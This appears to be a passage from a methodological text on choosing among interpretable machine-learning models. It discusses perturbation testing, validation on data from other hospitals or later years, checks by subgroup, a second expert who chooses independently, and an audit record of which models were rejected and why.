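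A perturbation test adds small random errors to the inputs. Suppose two trees are equally accurate, but one splits patients at a blood pressure of 120 and the other at 90. There are about 40 patients at each whole-number reading near 120, but only 5 at each one near 90. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, their average size is about 2.4 points. Adding them would move about 40 × 2.4 = 96 patients across the first cut-off, but only 12 across the second. The second tree's predictions are more stable, though the test does not show that they are more often right.

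Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a method for choosing models. They make several copies of each validation case, changing the inputs slightly but not the outcomes. They repeat this to produce many noisy validation sets and score every model on each one. They then rank the models by a summary such as the 25th percentile of these scores, which favours models that rarely do badly.

In simulations where they knew the right model, this method found it more often than a single validation set did. They also tested it on two medical data sets, and in one comparison assumed that a hospital could treat only a tenth of the patients. They measured how many more true cases a model would find than random selection. The table shows how often each method chose the model that did better on separate test data:

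| Data | Perturbation method | Single validation set | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical cancer | 60.0% | 26.7% | 13.3% |
| Breast cancer | 52.0% | 20.0% | 28.0% |

These results probably overstate the method's advantage, because the researchers report them at the noise level where that advantage was largest. This is the same bias as choosing the best scorer. The best level was 0.01 for the cervical cancer data but 0.2 to 0.3 for the breast cancer data. For another measure on the cervical cancer data, it was one millionth, which should hardly change the inputs, so chance may explain part of that gain.

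Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may do no better than ordinary validation if the noise is unrealistic. They suggest asking experts how much real measurements vary. A nurse may know, for example, how much two blood-pressure readings from the same patient usually differ. The test also cannot detect a misleading pattern in accurate records. Adding noise to the pneumonia data would not reveal that asthmatic patients had received better care.

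### Other sites, other periods and subgroups

An analyst can test models under conditions that actually occurred by using data from another hospital or a later year. The analyst should test the whole shortlist, since the ranking can change. For the 1,000 eye-pressure models described earlier, the ranking on British patients was almost unrelated to the ranking on non-British patients. If only old data are available, the analyst can train on the earlier years and keep the latest year for testing. A pattern that holds at both hospitals may still not be causal.

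Once the analyst has used data to choose a model, those data no longer give an unbiased estimate of its accuracy, so the final test needs cases that played no part in the choice.

Results by subgroup can reveal faults that overall figures don't show. Correll and colleagues' bar-exam model wrongly predicts failure for every Black man who passed and for nobody else who passed. Its overall accuracy is only 1.1 percentage points lower than that of a model that predicts everyone will pass, but error rates by race and sex would make the fault obvious.

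Smaller differences are harder to judge. In a group of 50 people, an accuracy of 72% has a standard error of 6.3 points. If the analyst checks 20 independent groups with a test that gives false alarms 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The expert should therefore name the most important groups in advance and treat an unexpected result elsewhere as a reason to collect more data.

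### A second expert and a written record

The loan study shows why a second expert should choose independently. Participants who agreed on why a curve had its shape still made different decisions about it. If the second expert sees the first expert's choice, they may look for reasons to agree.

When two experts choose different trees, the analyst can count the cases on which the trees make different predictions. If the trees differ on 30 of 1,000 people, the experts can look at those cases together and discuss which predictions are more plausible. They may find that they disagree about a fact, which more data might settle, or about a value judgement, which the organisation has to make. When experts agree, their agreement is weaker evidence that they chose well if they had the same training, because they may share a mistaken belief.

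The team should also keep a record of the choice. One participant in the loan study, who worked in finance, said GAM Changer's edit history would help in writing documentation for auditors. A record should also include the models that the expert rejected. Here is an invented one for the bail example, in which a data scientist started with 1,365 trees:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 1,365 trees with a loss within 5% of the lowest |
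| Requirement set in advance | No tree may use age or sex; 1,332 excluded |
| Rejected after reading | 14 trees: risk falls as prior offences rise |
| Rejected after reading | 9 trees: an endpoint has fewer than 30 people |
| Shortlist | 10 trees, compared on 1,000 validation cases |
| Second expert | Chose a different tree; predictions differ for 3% of people |
| Final test | 1,000 unused cases, opened once after the choice |

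An auditor can use the number of candidates to estimate how much luck may have inflated the winner's validation score. Dating each entry makes it harder to invent a reason afterwards. The record is also useful if a reason turns out to be wrong. If new data showed that the risk of reoffending does fall after a certain number of offences, the team could reconsider the 14 trees it had rejected for that pattern.
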